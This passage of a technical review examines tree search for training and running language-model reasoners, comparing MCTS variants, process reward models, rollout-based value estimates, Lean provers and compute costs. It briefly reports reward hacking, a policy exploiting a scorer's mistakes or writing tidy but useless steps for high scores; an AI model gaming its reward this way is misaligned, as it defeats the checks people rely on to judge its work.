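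The table shows average accuracy on five competitions with 150 problems in total. "Plain" means ordinary sampling at test time, and "search" means standard MCTS.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, plain | Qwen2.5-7B, search | Qwen3-4B, plain | Qwen3-4B, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 21.63 | 27.54 | 51.96 | 59.67 |
| DAPO with entropy bonus | 23.92 | 28.08 | 53.38 | 60.33 |
| DAPO with MERCI | 23.50 | 28.13 | 53.83 | 60.04 |
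| Standard MCTS | 22.33 | 27.83 | 53.29 | 62.13 |
| MCTS with pseudo-counts | 24.25 | 29.00 | 54.00 | 63.79 |

Using pseudo-counts in both training and test-time search gave the best scores, 32.79% and 66.50%. The paper's headline gains, 4.96 and 4.37 points, compare these scores with those from standard MCTS in both places. Most of the improvement comes from the test-time search, where switching from visit counts to pseudo-counts adds 3.79 and 2.71 points with the trained model held fixed.

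Sharing counts may not explain that part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues freeze the added layer at test time, so revisiting a branch no longer raises its pseudo-count, and its bonus no longer falls as a result. The theorem is about counts that grow with every visit. The frozen version instead steers the search towards steps that were unusual in training, which may be useful but is a different mechanism.

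For training, the plain columns matter most because they show what the model can do without search. In those columns, standard MCTS beats DAPO by only 0.70 and 1.33 points, and adding pseudo-counts raises the lead to 2.62 and 2.04 points. But the best method without a tree trails the pseudo-count version by just 0.33 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.17 on Qwen3-4B, or about half a problem and a quarter of a problem out of 150. MERCI is the most informative comparison because it uses similar novelty counts. It achieves about 70% of the pseudo-count version's improvement over DAPO on one model and 90% on the other, so most of the training benefit seems to come from encouraging unfamiliar steps, with or without a tree.

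The role of the tree's counts is less clear, because in another of the paper's experiments pseudo-counts inside the training tree helped one model and not the other. Zhang and colleagues trained a version that still selected unfamiliar traces but used ordinary visit counts in the tree. With standard MCTS at test time, this version scored 30.63% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 29.00% for the full method. On Qwen3-4B it scored 62.17%, compared with 63.79% for the full method.

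The results are somewhat more favourable on question answering with a Wikipedia search tool. Without tree search at test time, training with pseudo-counts beat the best tree-free method by 0.72 points on a Qwen model and 1.14 on a Llama model. It therefore ranked first in all four comparisons without test-time search, though always by a small margin. With tree search in both training and testing, it beat standard MCTS by 2.26 and 1.71 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gains over standard MCTS were smaller than in mathematics because there were fewer options to choose between. The trees had an average of 1.82 effective branches at the first level, compared with 4.05 in mathematics. Even for competition problems, then, the effective number of options is closer to that in chess than to 10¹⁰⁰.

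Pseudo-counts lengthened training by at most 20% over standard MCTS. At test time on AIME problems, they reduced generated tokens by 22% on Qwen3-4B and 42% on Qwen2.5-7B, while running time stayed about the same.

These are useful improvements to tree search, but they make a weak case for it as a training method, because an entropy bonus is much simpler and gets almost the same result. The experiment also trains each model on its own trees as it goes, so it doesn't test whether the traces would make good fine-tuning data for a different model.

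### Merging duplicates and choosing where to branch

A more direct remedy for duplicates is to merge them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model to recognise equivalent steps. After each expansion, they group the new steps by meaning and treat each group as a single node. On GSM8K, merging cut the tokens MCTS used per problem from 10,700 to 3,030, while accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.5%. On MATH, tokens fell from 59,000 to 20,300 and accuracy rose from 37.4% to 38.0%. *Chopping Trees* (2025) describes a similar method that merges equivalent steps before they join the tree.

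Huang and colleagues instead create fewer branches wherever the candidate steps look alike. With Qwen3-32B on 500 MATH problems, this cut MCTS's token use from about 134,000 per problem to 14,000, and accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. On AIME 2024, token use fell by only 31%, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 23.3%.

Savings this large with almost no loss of accuracy are good evidence that much of the tree was redundant, but the methods mostly reach the same answers with less compute. Merging three versions of the common opening leaves room for more children, but one of those children still has to contain the rare opening that works.

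Other researchers try to find new ideas by branching where the model is unsure. *TreeRL* starts with complete responses, picks the tokens the model gave the lowest probability, and writes new continuations from there to the end. On 500 Olympiad-level problems, it started with six responses and wrote four new continuations for each. At least one of the resulting 30 responses was right for 56.9% of problems. Branching at random points gave 54.8% with slightly more tokens, and 16 independent samples gave 52.4% with slightly fewer. At about four times the budget, the three scores were 71.0%, 70.0% and 67.4%. So most of the advantage over independent sampling came from branching at all, and choosing uncertain tokens added one or two points.

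An uncertain token doesn't always mark a choice between ideas. *TreeAdv* (2026) notes that many such tokens are whitespace, brackets or formatting symbols, and keeps a list of tokens where the search may not branch. In *TreeRL*, the most common branching points included "But", "Since" and "wait", which often begin a new thought, but also a symbol that only opens a formula.

Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, also found that uncertain tokens tend to cluster in one short stretch of a trace, so a search that branches at them keeps resampling the same passage. (*TreeRL* reports that its branching points were spread fairly evenly, but it pooled many responses, which could hide clusters within each one.) Yu and colleagues instead average the uncertainty over each sentence and branch at the start of the most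 uncertain sentences. With a fixed budget, this found a right answer for 17.3% of problems, compared with 12.0% for branching at uncertain tokens, 13.3% at evenly spaced points and 10.0% at random points.

Yu and colleagues also used pass@k to test whether branching gives a model new abilities. When they reran *TreeRL*'s method on two small Qwen models, it beat GRPO by 1.0 and 0.2 points with one attempt but trailed it by 2.1 and 1.6 points with many attempts (8 or 64, depending on the test). Their own method beat GRPO by 6.7 and 2.1 points with many attempts. This is some of the best evidence that a tree can widen what a model learns. But their method also gives hard problems more branches and rewards branches for differing from each other, so the choice of branching points may explain only part of the gain.

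### When a larger search does worse

A search may get stuck in local optima less because of language than because of how it divides its visits. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, tested the AlphaZero-style method of Feng and colleagues with larger budgets. They used Llama2-7B, an old and fairly weak model, on GSM8K and on Game24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Accuracy fell when the search grew from medium to large.

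| Task and method | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, AlphaZero-style search | 56.0 | 56.7 | 53.6 |
| GSM8K, ReSCALE | 55.1 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Game24, AlphaZero-style search | 74.4 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Game24, ReSCALE | 71.6 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

Ugadiarov and colleagues examined trees that had led to wrong answers and found that the search had put most of its visits into a few branches. The final choice favoured the most visited branch, so an early preference could decide the outcome even when a better option was already in the tree.

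Their alternative, ReSCALE, changes the selection rule but not the model. At the root, it scores candidates by the policy's probability plus random noise and keeps the top few. It then divides the passes among them using a procedure called Sequential Halving. With eight candidates and 24 passes, for example, each candidate first gets one pass. The better four then get two each, and the best two get four each before the search picks a winner. A promising branch can't use up most of the passes early on, because all surviving candidates get equal numbers. On GSM8K, with one set of search settings, ReSCALE reached 60.1%. Restoring the old selection rule at the root lowered the score by 4.7 points, while removing the noise lowered it by 1.7.

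Ugadiarov and colleagues used search only to answer questions, so they didn't show that ReSCALE produces better training data. But their result suggests another possible explanation for DeepSeek's failure. DeepSeek blamed its local optima on the limit it had placed on each node, and didn't report its selection rule. If that rule also concentrated visits too early, some good steps may have been in the tree but visited too few times to be identified as good.

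## The second objection: the value of an unfinished solution is hard to estimate

DeepSeek's second reason for abandoning tree search was that its value model could not identify the right step well enough, even when that step was in the tree. The value model guided every step of the search, so its mistakes directly affected the solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* calls training a fine-grained value model "inherently difficult" and contrasts this with AlphaGo, whose success depended on a value model that improved during training.

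DeepSeek also tried process reward models and had three complaints about them:

1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is right. Labels from models may be unreliable, and people can't label enough steps.
3. A policy trained to please a scorer learns to exploit its mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Retraining the scorer takes more compute and complicates the whole process.

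DeepSeek had seen signs of reward hacking elsewhere in R1's training. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, it used a model of human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to hacking.

The third complaint matters less when search only generates training data. A verifier still checks every final answer, so a bad step score can waste compute or favour a badly reasoned trace, but it can't add a wrong answer to the dataset. DeepSeek also found that process reward models ranked finished answers well and could help guide a search, but objected that they added too little to large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the compute.

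### How many rollouts does one step need?

A search can estimate a step's value from rollouts or with a learned scorer. Rollouts are slow because the policy has to finish the solution many times. A scorer is fast but needs labelled steps to learn from, and those labels often come from rollouts and contain their errors.

The first kind of error is random noise. If a step has true value θ, the chance that the policy reaches the right answer from there, then an estimate from n rollouts has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of

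√(θ(1 − θ) / n)

Suppose one step has a true value of 0.6 and another 0.5. With eight rollouts each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.24/8 + 0.25/8), or about 0.25, which is two and a half times the real gap. The worse step will look better 25% of the time and tie another 18%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 200 rollouts per step. At 1,000 tokens per rollout, the search would use 400,000 tokens to compare two steps.

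Eight rollouts will almost always distinguish a step worth 0.9 from one worth 0.1, but small differences seem to be more common. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each step in solutions to MATH problems changed the chance of success, and found that most steps barely changed it. Choosing the worse of two similar steps barely lowers the chance of success, but the search still has to run the rollouts.

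Choosing the step with the highest of several noisy estimates also biases the result upwards. If five steps all have a true value of 0.5 and each gets eight rollouts, the highest estimate will average 0.70. The search selects for luck as well as quality, which is a mild version of the problem behind reward hacking. UCT corrects some of this bias because it keeps returning to the step that looks best, and later rollouts pull that step's average back towards its true value.

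### Right answers after wrong steps

More rollouts reduce noise, but they don't fix bias. In the rectangle problem, suppose the model writes "4 and 6 give 26, still too big". The product is wrong, but the policy can go on to try 3 and 7 just as easily, so rollouts will give the step a high value. Conversely, a correct step in a hard problem may score zero because the policy is too weak to finish from there.

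Whether this counts as bias depends on how the estimate is used. Rollouts give an unbiased estimate of the current policy's chance of success, which is what a value model should predict. But a process reward model should measure whether the step itself is correct, and rollouts are a poor test of that.

Early work on automatic labels accepted this problem because human labels were expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) sampled eight rollouts from each step of about 440,000 solutions to school maths problems, and labelled a step good if at least one rollout reached the right answer. It then trained a scorer on these labels and used it to pick the best of 256 solutions. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 500 MATH problems, the scorer's choices were right 44.5% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a majority vote and 40.4% for a scorer that judged only whole solutions.

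Wang and colleagues also checked 160 steps from GSM8K, the primary-school problems, by hand. With four rollouts per step, 86% of the automatic labels were right. With more than four, accuracy fell, which they attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct. Suppose the policy recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time. The chance that at least one rollout succeeds is 34% with four rollouts, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64, so adding rollouts makes it more likely that the step is mislabelled. Using the share of successful rollouts as the label avoids this problem, and those labels moved closer to the human ones as the number of rollouts grew. But scorers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally well.

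*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) greatly reduced the compute needed for labelling. Its method, OmegaPRM, finds the first error in a wrong solution by binary search. It runs eight rollouts from the middle of the solution. If any succeeds, the first half is presumably sound and the error is in the second half. If none does, the error is probably in the first half. The method then repeats this on the suspect half, so a solution cut into 16 pieces needs about four checks instead of 16. It also stores the rollouts in a tree so that it can search them for errors. With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, while checking every step produced 200,000.

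The pieces were stretches of text of roughly equal length, and the method still worked, which makes DeepSeek's first complaint seem less serious. However, one wrong check sends the binary search into the wrong half. If each of four checks is right 90% of the time, all four are right 66% of the time. To limit such errors, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were very easy or very hard for the policy.

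Their headline result was a rise from 51% to 69.4% on 500 MATH problems for a version of Google's Gemini Pro. Most of the gain came from a plain majority vote over 64 answers, which reached 67.2%. Weighting the votes by the scorer's ratings added the other 2.2 points. The scorer beat one trained on human labels, which reached 67.6%. In May 2025, *MM-PRM*, a paper on maths problems with images, still described labelling by MCTS as the most effective approach.

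Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba had already published strong evidence against labels from rollouts in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They labelled the same 860,000 solutions in two ways, once with eight rollouts per step and once with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge. They then trained one scorer on each set of labels, and a third on 264,000 examples labelled by people.

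They tested the scorers on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution or recognise that there is none. The table gives F1 scores, which combine accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones and are low if either accuracy is low. OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain the hardest problems. The last column shows how often the solution each scorer picked from eight had the right answer, averaged over seven other tests.

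| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts per step | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Model as judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Labels from rollouts worked best on primary-school problems and very badly on hard ones, where good step scores would be most useful. The human labels gave the best results on hard problems, even though there were far fewer of them and they all came from MATH.

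The order is reversed in the best-of-8 column, where a majority vote (66.2%) also beat all three scorers. This is probably because best-of-8 only tests whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't penalise a scorer for approving bad reasoning. People who checked solutions with correct answers found wrong steps in many of them, especially on harder problems. On ProcessBench solutions with correct answers but wrong steps, a scorer trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels caught 3.8% of the errors, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

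Zhang and colleagues got much better results by combining the two automatic methods. They kept only the solutions where the rollouts and the judge agreed on the first error's location, about 40% of the total. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on a larger dataset filtered this way reached an average F1 of 73.5, above the scorer trained on human labels. It picked the right answer from eight candidates 67.6% of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini was better at finding errors, with an F1 of 87.9, just from reading the solutions as a judge. DeepSeek's second objection was therefore fair for rollouts but weaker for a strong judge, and it has probably weakened further as models have improved.

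### Can a value model tell sibling steps apart?

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested DeepSeek's claim about value models more directly. They studied the value model that PPO trains alongside the policy, using a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek maths model. They estimated reference values by running 256 rollouts from each step, which kept the standard error at 0.03 or less.

For most of the training run, the value model did little better than chance at picking the best of five next steps sampled from the same point. Yet it looked well trained by a standard measure, because its predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in results.

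These two results are compatible. Much of the variance in outcomes is probably between easy and hard problems, so a model can predict outcomes well by recognising which problems are easy. Sibling steps belong to the same problem, so choosing between them requires estimating what difference each new step makes, which the value model did poorly.

Nine rollouts per step picked the best of the five steps far more often than the value model did. Their estimates were within 0.05 of the reference value 70–90% of the time, compared with at most 65% for the value model. Nine rollouts have a standard error of 0.17 when a step's value is near 0.5, so many steps must have been almost certain to fail or almost certain to succeed, where nearly all rollouts agree. The rollouts also became more accurate later in a solution, while the value model became less accurate.

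Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the value model with rollouts during reinforcement learning. Each round of training took up to twice as long, but the new method matched PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the total time. A language model can resume from any point in a text, so a search can also use rollouts instead of a value model to estimate the value of steps. The experiment did not include tree search, though, and it used the extra rollouts only to estimate values, not to train the policy.

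Rollouts also have the advantage of always reflecting the current policy, while a learned scorer can fall behind as the policy improves. Before reinforcement learning, the *Math-Shepherd* scorer was better than a majority vote at choosing among a Mistral model's answers to MATH problems (37.3% against 35.1%). After the researchers trained the model using the scorer's ratings as rewards, the majority vote was better (42.3% against 41.1%). They suspected that the scorer was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model. AlphaZero dealt with this by continually retraining its value model, which DeepSeek found hard to do with language.

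### Scoring the calculation or the plan

A good tree search should be able to drop a bad plan early. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?*, tested whether scorers trained on search data could help. They ran MCTS with Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 500 passes per problem and had the model write each step as a plan in words and the equations that carried it out. They trained scorers only on pairs of steps whose estimated values differed by more than 0.7, which should have removed most of the noise.

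At each step, the policy proposed five candidates and a scorer picked one. The scorers differed in how much of the solution they received as input.

| What the scorer saw | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No scorer | 78.5 | 31.2 |
| All words and equations | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| All equations, no words | 85.8 | 39.6 |
| Only the newest equations | 82.1 | 37.5 |
| All earlier work and the next plan, but not its equations | 79.4 | 31.0 |

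Removing the words made almost no difference. But the scorer didn't help at all on MATH when it had to judge a plan before seeing its equations. Scorers built on a second model showed the same pattern on MATH, although the plan-only scorer built on that model gained 3.3 points on GSM8K.

These scorers therefore seem to be much better at recognising sound mathematics than at predicting whether an approach will work. This helps catch errors, but it doesn't help a search choose between approaches. The scorer that saw only the newest equations gained 6.3 points, compared with 7.4 for the one that saw everything, so a policy might earn high scores by writing tidy equations that don't advance the solution. Ma and colleagues used small models from 2024, and a stronger scorer may be better at judging plans.

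### Searching with a better scorer

The improved 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer provides a fairer test of tree search because it was among the best available at its size. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) paired it with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and compared several kinds of search on 23 maths test sets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
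|---|---|
| Best-of-8, chosen by the score of the last step | 72.7 |
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial solutions at each step | 71.9 |
| Greedy search, which keeps only the best of six next steps | 71.6 |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 71.4 |
| MCTS | 71.2 |
| Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring state | 46.0 |

No tree search did significantly better than best-of-8, and all of them generated considerably more text. The ranking makes sense if the scores for unfinished solutions are unreliable, because best-first search relies entirely on those scores and did worst by far. The correlation between the scores and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were also less reliable on test sets that differed from the scorer's training data.

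The MCTS result is harder to interpret. This version of MCTS scored only finished solutions and averaged those scores back up the tree, so inaccurate scores for unfinished solutions can't have affected it directly. It may have failed to beat best-of-8 because the scorer also misjudged finished solutions. At least one of the eight independent solutions was correct for 79.8% of problems, but the scorer picked a correct one about seven percentage points less often.

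For training data, an answer key would remove that last source of error, since a verifier could find every right answer among the eight. It would then matter whether a tree produces a right answer for more problems than independent samples do, which Cinquin and colleagues did not set out to test. They also tested only one policy with one scorer. But their result does show that a scorer can be good at finding errors in ProcessBench and still guide a search poorly.

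### Formal proof: exact checks at every step

In formal proof, a program can check every step as well as the final result. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can verify. A prover starts from a goal and a list of known facts, and proposes a tactic, a short command that changes the goal. Lean either rejects the tactic or returns what is left to prove.

Proving theorems in Lean deals with all three of DeepSeek's complaints about process reward models. Each tactic is a step, Lean checks whether it is valid, and a policy can't get Lean to accept a false proof. However, a valid step may do nothing to help complete the proof.

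For example, the rectangle problem can be stated as a theorem: if a + b = 10 and ab = 21, then a² + b² = 58. Lean would reject a step based on the false identity a² + b² = (a + b)² − ab. But if the prover proposes to show that a = 3 and derive the theorem from that, Lean accepts the plan, because a = 3 does imply b = 7 and 9 + 49 = 58. The prover can never show that a = 3, since a could also be 7, so the step has a value of zero even though it is valid.

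A prover therefore still has to estimate which valid steps are promising, and some of the strongest provers use tree search with a value model to do so. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which, together with the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

In AlphaProof's search, as *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes it, each node is a proof state (the remaining goals and the known facts) and each edge is a tactic. A neural network proposes tactics and estimates the value of each new state. The value is close to zero when the proof is nearly finished and strongly negative when much remains to be done or the state may be a dead end. The search uses these estimates much as AlphaZero does.

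If a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the tree records that the prover has to prove all of them. Once the prover has proved one part, it keeps that result while it works on the others. This is close to having the perfect check in the earlier example of a solution that needs five insights.

Finished proofs also provide good training data for a value model. Lean has confirmed that every state along the proof can lead to a complete proof, so none of the states' labels come from lucky guesses. Failed searches are less informative, because an unproved goal could be impossible to prove or merely difficult.

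*Aristotle* (2025) describes another prover that combines MCTS with a learned value function. One model proposes tactics and estimates values, and it can use an informal proof as a guide. The search uses progressive widening, which samples more tactics at a node as the search returns to it. This avoids the fixed limit on each node that trapped DeepSeek's search in local optima. The search can prove many university-level and Olympiad-level problems by itself, and for larger tasks it can run inside a wider reasoning process.

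*Prover Agent* (2025) lists several other provers that use a simpler method, best-first search, which did badly with the Qwen scorer. One of them, HunyuanProver, guides the search with a "distance critic". Exact checks probably help provers a great deal, since the search can discard every invalid step immediately. But they can't be the only reason for the difference in results, because proof states are also compact and tactics are short.

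### DeepSeek's own provers

DeepSeek used tree search for formal proof five months before it published R1. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (2024) introduced RMaxTS, a variant of MCTS that rewards exploring different proof paths, so it doesn't depend on a learned estimate of how close a proof is to completion.

The gain from tree search over independent sampling was small. On ProofNet, a set of undergraduate-level theorems, a fine-tuned version of the model made 3,200 attempts per theorem and proved 20.9% by writing separate whole proofs and 21.9% with tree search. With eight times as many attempts, the figures rose to 22.9% and 24.8%.

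DeepSeek left tree search out of its next prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in 2025. The new prover relied on reinforcement learning and on splitting a theorem into smaller claims that the model could prove separately. Lean can still check each part independently, which is one of the main benefits of a proof tree, but this approach needs no value model to rank branches. Exact checks make tree search more practical, but they also help methods that don't use it.

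Tree search was still used for formal proof in 2026. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) uses a search guided by an AI agent to help prove that software is correct. The paper describes a common design in which reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose tactics, and a tree search tries them and backtracks when they fail. It also describes test-time reinforcement learning, in which systems such as AlphaProof keep training on the problem they are trying to solve. This could help with scorers that fall behind, because the model adapts to the proof it is working on.

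### What survives when checks are exact

DeepSeek's objection still holds in part, because it is hard to predict which valid step will lead to a solution. Lean can't make that prediction, and a proof search can still waste most of its time on valid steps that don't lead to a proof. But AlphaProof and Aristotle show that a value model can be useful without being very accurate. If it misjudges a branch, the prover loses time, but it doesn't accept a false proof or learn from one.

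Ordinary written maths with an answer key falls somewhere in between. The verifier catches wrong answers but not wrong steps, though strong judges can now find many of those. Predicting which approach will work is much harder, and rollouts are still the most reliable way to do it. For maths problems with known answers, the second objection is therefore mostly about how much compute good estimates require.

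## The third objection: search costs more than sampling for the same gain

Even a search that finds good steps can waste computing time if independent sampling would have brought the same improvement with less computation. Researchers moved away from tree search in large part because of the computation it required. Min and colleagues abandoned their search framework partly because it was slow, and the tree searches that Cinquin and colleagues tested generated considerably more text than best-of-8 without beating it. The strength of the objection depends on what a comparison keeps equal.

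### What a fair comparison holds equal

Researchers can match four costs, and matching one often leaves the others far apart:

- Generated tokens measure how much text the policy writes. This is the usual yardstick.
- Verifier and scorer calls add up when a model has to read every step. A judge that reads a long trace and answers in one word uses real compute but adds almost nothing to the token count.
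- Running time, often given in GPU-hours, includes the time that chips spend waiting.
- Training compute grows with the number of traces the model learns from, however cheap they were to generate.

Suppose a search runs 64 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each, all starting from the question. The search generates 640,000 tokens, while 16 independent samples of the same length use 160,000. If the search solves a few more problems than the 16 samples, that is weak evidence that search works better, because the same number of tokens would have produced 64 samples.

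However, the model has to generate the beginning that branches share only once. If it generates one rollout in full and reuses half of an earlier trace for each of the other 63, the total is 10,000 + 63 × 5,000 = 325,000 tokens. That is about half the original total, but still about twice as many tokens as the 16 independent traces use.

The same saving can go into more traces instead of a smaller bill. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple rule for this. A branch that starts at a random point in a trace costs about half as much as a full trace, so M complete traces with N branches each match the cost of G independent traces when

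M × (1 + N/2) ≈ G

For G = 16, the budget allows four complete traces with six branches each, which gives 28 finished traces. *TreeRL* proves more generally that, for the same number of tokens, a tree with one round of branching yields between 4/3 and 2 times as many traces as independent sampling, and a tree with two rounds yields up to 2.4 times as many. The proof assumes that all complete traces have the same length and that branching points are spread evenly.

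Traces that share a beginning are less useful than independent ones because they also share any mistakes in it. Suppose a solution has two halves of equal length, and the policy gets one half right 50% of the time and the other 5%. The budget for 16 independent traces could instead be used to generate eight first halves with three continuations each, which gives 24 traces.

| Where the difficulty lies | Solved by 16 independent traces | Solved by the tree of 24 |
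|---|---|---|
| In the second half | 33% | 45% |
| In the first half | 33% | 30% |

Tree search finds at least one correct trace for more problems than sampling does when the hard part comes after the branching point, and for slightly fewer when it comes before. In both cases the tree produces more correct traces on average, 0.6 per problem compared with 0.4 for sampling. Counting correct traces therefore overstates the tree's advantage, and the share of problems with at least one correct trace is the stricter test.

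### Why trees can save tokens and lose time

A GPU can generate many traces in parallel in not much more time than it needs for one, so sixteen independent traces can start together and finish when the longest does. In a tree search, a branch can't start until the text before it has been generated. If a search on one question runs its 64 rollouts strictly one after another, it generates all 325,000 tokens in sequence, which takes about 32 times as long as generating 10,000.

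Running many questions at the same time hides most of this delay, since the chip can work on one tree while another waits. This works well for data made before training, because no particular tree has to finish soon. The finished dataset can also train several models, which spreads the search compute across them. In reinforcement learning, the next update usually has to wait for traces from the current policy, and those traces are used only in that run.

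*TreeRL* avoids the worst of the delay by growing its trees in about two rounds. It still generates traces about half as fast as independent sampling, because the software that runs language models has no special support for trees.

Search time also depends on how the software manages memory. As a model generates text, it stores intermediate results for all the text so far in the KV cache. Branches with the same beginning can share the results for that beginning, but only if the software keeps them until the search returns to it. Otherwise the GPU has to process the beginning again, which takes time but doesn't add to the number of generated tokens.

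### Data made before training

The most direct test of the objection appeared in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's report on R1. *FastMCTS* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared tree search with rejection sampling as a source of fine-tuning data, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the policy for both and generating a similar number of tokens with each.

They changed standard MCTS in three ways to get more data out of each token:

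1. Standard MCTS uses a rollout to estimate a value and then throws the text away. FastMCTS keeps every step of the rollout in the tree, so each rollout is also a possible training trace.
2. The search doesn't always go down to the end of a branch. If a node's success rate is very high or very low, it stops there and branches. On easy problems this gives more varied solutions, and on hard ones it gives the search another chance to find a single correct path.
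3. The exploration constant in UCT shrinks where the success rate is low. In unpromising parts of the tree, the search therefore stays close to whatever has worked.

The FastMCTS paper's measures included verified tokens, meaning all the tokens in correct traces. On Chinese high-school problems, FastMCTS appears to have produced 1.34 times as many as rejection sampling and 1.93 times as many as plain MCTS. That would put plain MCTS about 30% below rejection sampling, so the objection looks right for the textbook algorithm.

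*TreeRL* found the same ranking on Olympiad-level problems. For the same number of tokens, plain MCTS finished about twice as many responses as independent sampling but solved fewer problems. It also fell further behind *TreeRL*'s own tree search as the budget grew.

For the training data, Li and colleagues used 46,000 English and 50,000 Chinese problems, after removing the easier ones. The table shows averages per problem.

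| | Rejection sampling | FastMCTS |
|---|---|---|
| English: tokens generated | 27,800 | 26,200 |
| English: traces finished | 30 | 33 |
| English: correct traces | 3.46 | 5.88 |
| Chinese: tokens generated | 18,200 | 17,400 |
| Chinese: traces finished | 24 | 33 |
| Chinese: correct traces | 8.15 | 13.70 |

FastMCTS found about 70% more correct traces with slightly fewer tokens. On the English problems, most of the gain came from a higher success rate, with 18% of traces correct instead of 12%. Shared beginnings contributed little, cutting tokens per trace by only 14%. The success rate rose because the search keeps returning to beginnings that have already led to a right answer, so the extra traces repeat a good deal of text. Li and colleagues left open how that affects training.

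The comparison also counts only tokens from the sampling phase, leaving out those a 72-billion-parameter model used to judge the answers and check the intermediate steps. In addition, FastMCTS put a different random set of worked examples before each new branch. Li and colleagues credit these examples for the higher share of problems solved, but a researcher could use them with independent sampling too.

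A smaller experiment on 300 AIME problems gave each method 25 traces per problem. FastMCTS found 7.95 correct traces per problem and rejection sampling 7.22, but they solved nearly the same share of problems, 61.7% and 61.3%. As in the two-halves example, a tree can yield more correct traces without solving more problems. When Li and colleagues removed the rule for stopping early, FastMCTS's share fell to 55.9%. The tree still needed fewer tokens for its 25 traces, so comparing equal numbers of traces slightly favours rejection sampling.

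### Did the extra traces make better students?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and averaged its scores on eight maths tests. The starting model scored 49.7%.

| Correct traces allowed per problem | Rejection sampling | FastMCTS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 52.4 (111,000 traces) | 54.8 (132,000 traces) |
| Up to 10 | 52.0 (167,000) | 54.7 (223,000) |
| Up to 16 | 52.7 (197,000) | 55.6 (288,000) |

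The lead is 2.4 to 2.9 points. (The paper's abstract gives 3.9, which includes an extra round of preference training on pairs from the tree. The rejection sampling baseline had no such round.)

Three-quarters of the 2.9-point lead comes from solving six more problems, three more out of 30 on AIME 2024 and three more out of 40 on AMC 2023. The gain on 500 MATH problems, from 70.0% to 74.0%, is more reliable because it amounts to 20 problems. For student models trained on the Chinese data, the lead on the 2024 university entrance exam was 1.4 points in every comparison, which is one problem out of 69.

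The lead is more likely to come from a better balance between easy and hard problems than from the number of traces. The student trained on 132,000 traces from trees beat the one trained on 197,000 independent samples, and adding more independent samples hardly helped. Trees gave 1.06 times as many correct traces as rejection sampling on the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale and about twice as many on the harder levels just below the top.

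But a researcher could also change that balance without a tree, by drawing four samples for an easy problem and 64 for a hard one. Li and colleagues didn't include this kind of rejection sampling. Their experiment shows that a well-designed tree can beat uniform sampling for a given number of tokens, which refutes the strongest form of the objection, but it doesn't show that the tree was necessary.

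### Trees during reinforcement learning

Many later projects grow trees during reinforcement learning instead of building a dataset first. The usual baseline is GRPO or DAPO, which learn from independent traces. *TreeRL*, *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) and the paper by Yu and colleagues each controlled for one of the four costs. The table gives average accuracy with ordinary sampling at test time, and the tests differ from paper to paper.

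| Work | Starting model | Independent traces | Trees | What they held roughly equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TreeRL* | Qwen-2.5-14B | 41.6 | 44.5 | Generated tokens |
| *TreeRL* | GLM4-9B | 27.2 | 29.3 | Generated tokens |
| Wu and colleagues | Nemotron 1.5B | 61.8 | 63.0 | GPU-hours |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 20.7 | 22.4 | Generated tokens |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 30.1 | 31.3 | Generated tokens |

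Tree search scores one to three points higher than sampling in every row. But each comparison matches only one of the four costs, and differences in the other three account for some of the gain.

### TreeRL: more training from the same tokens

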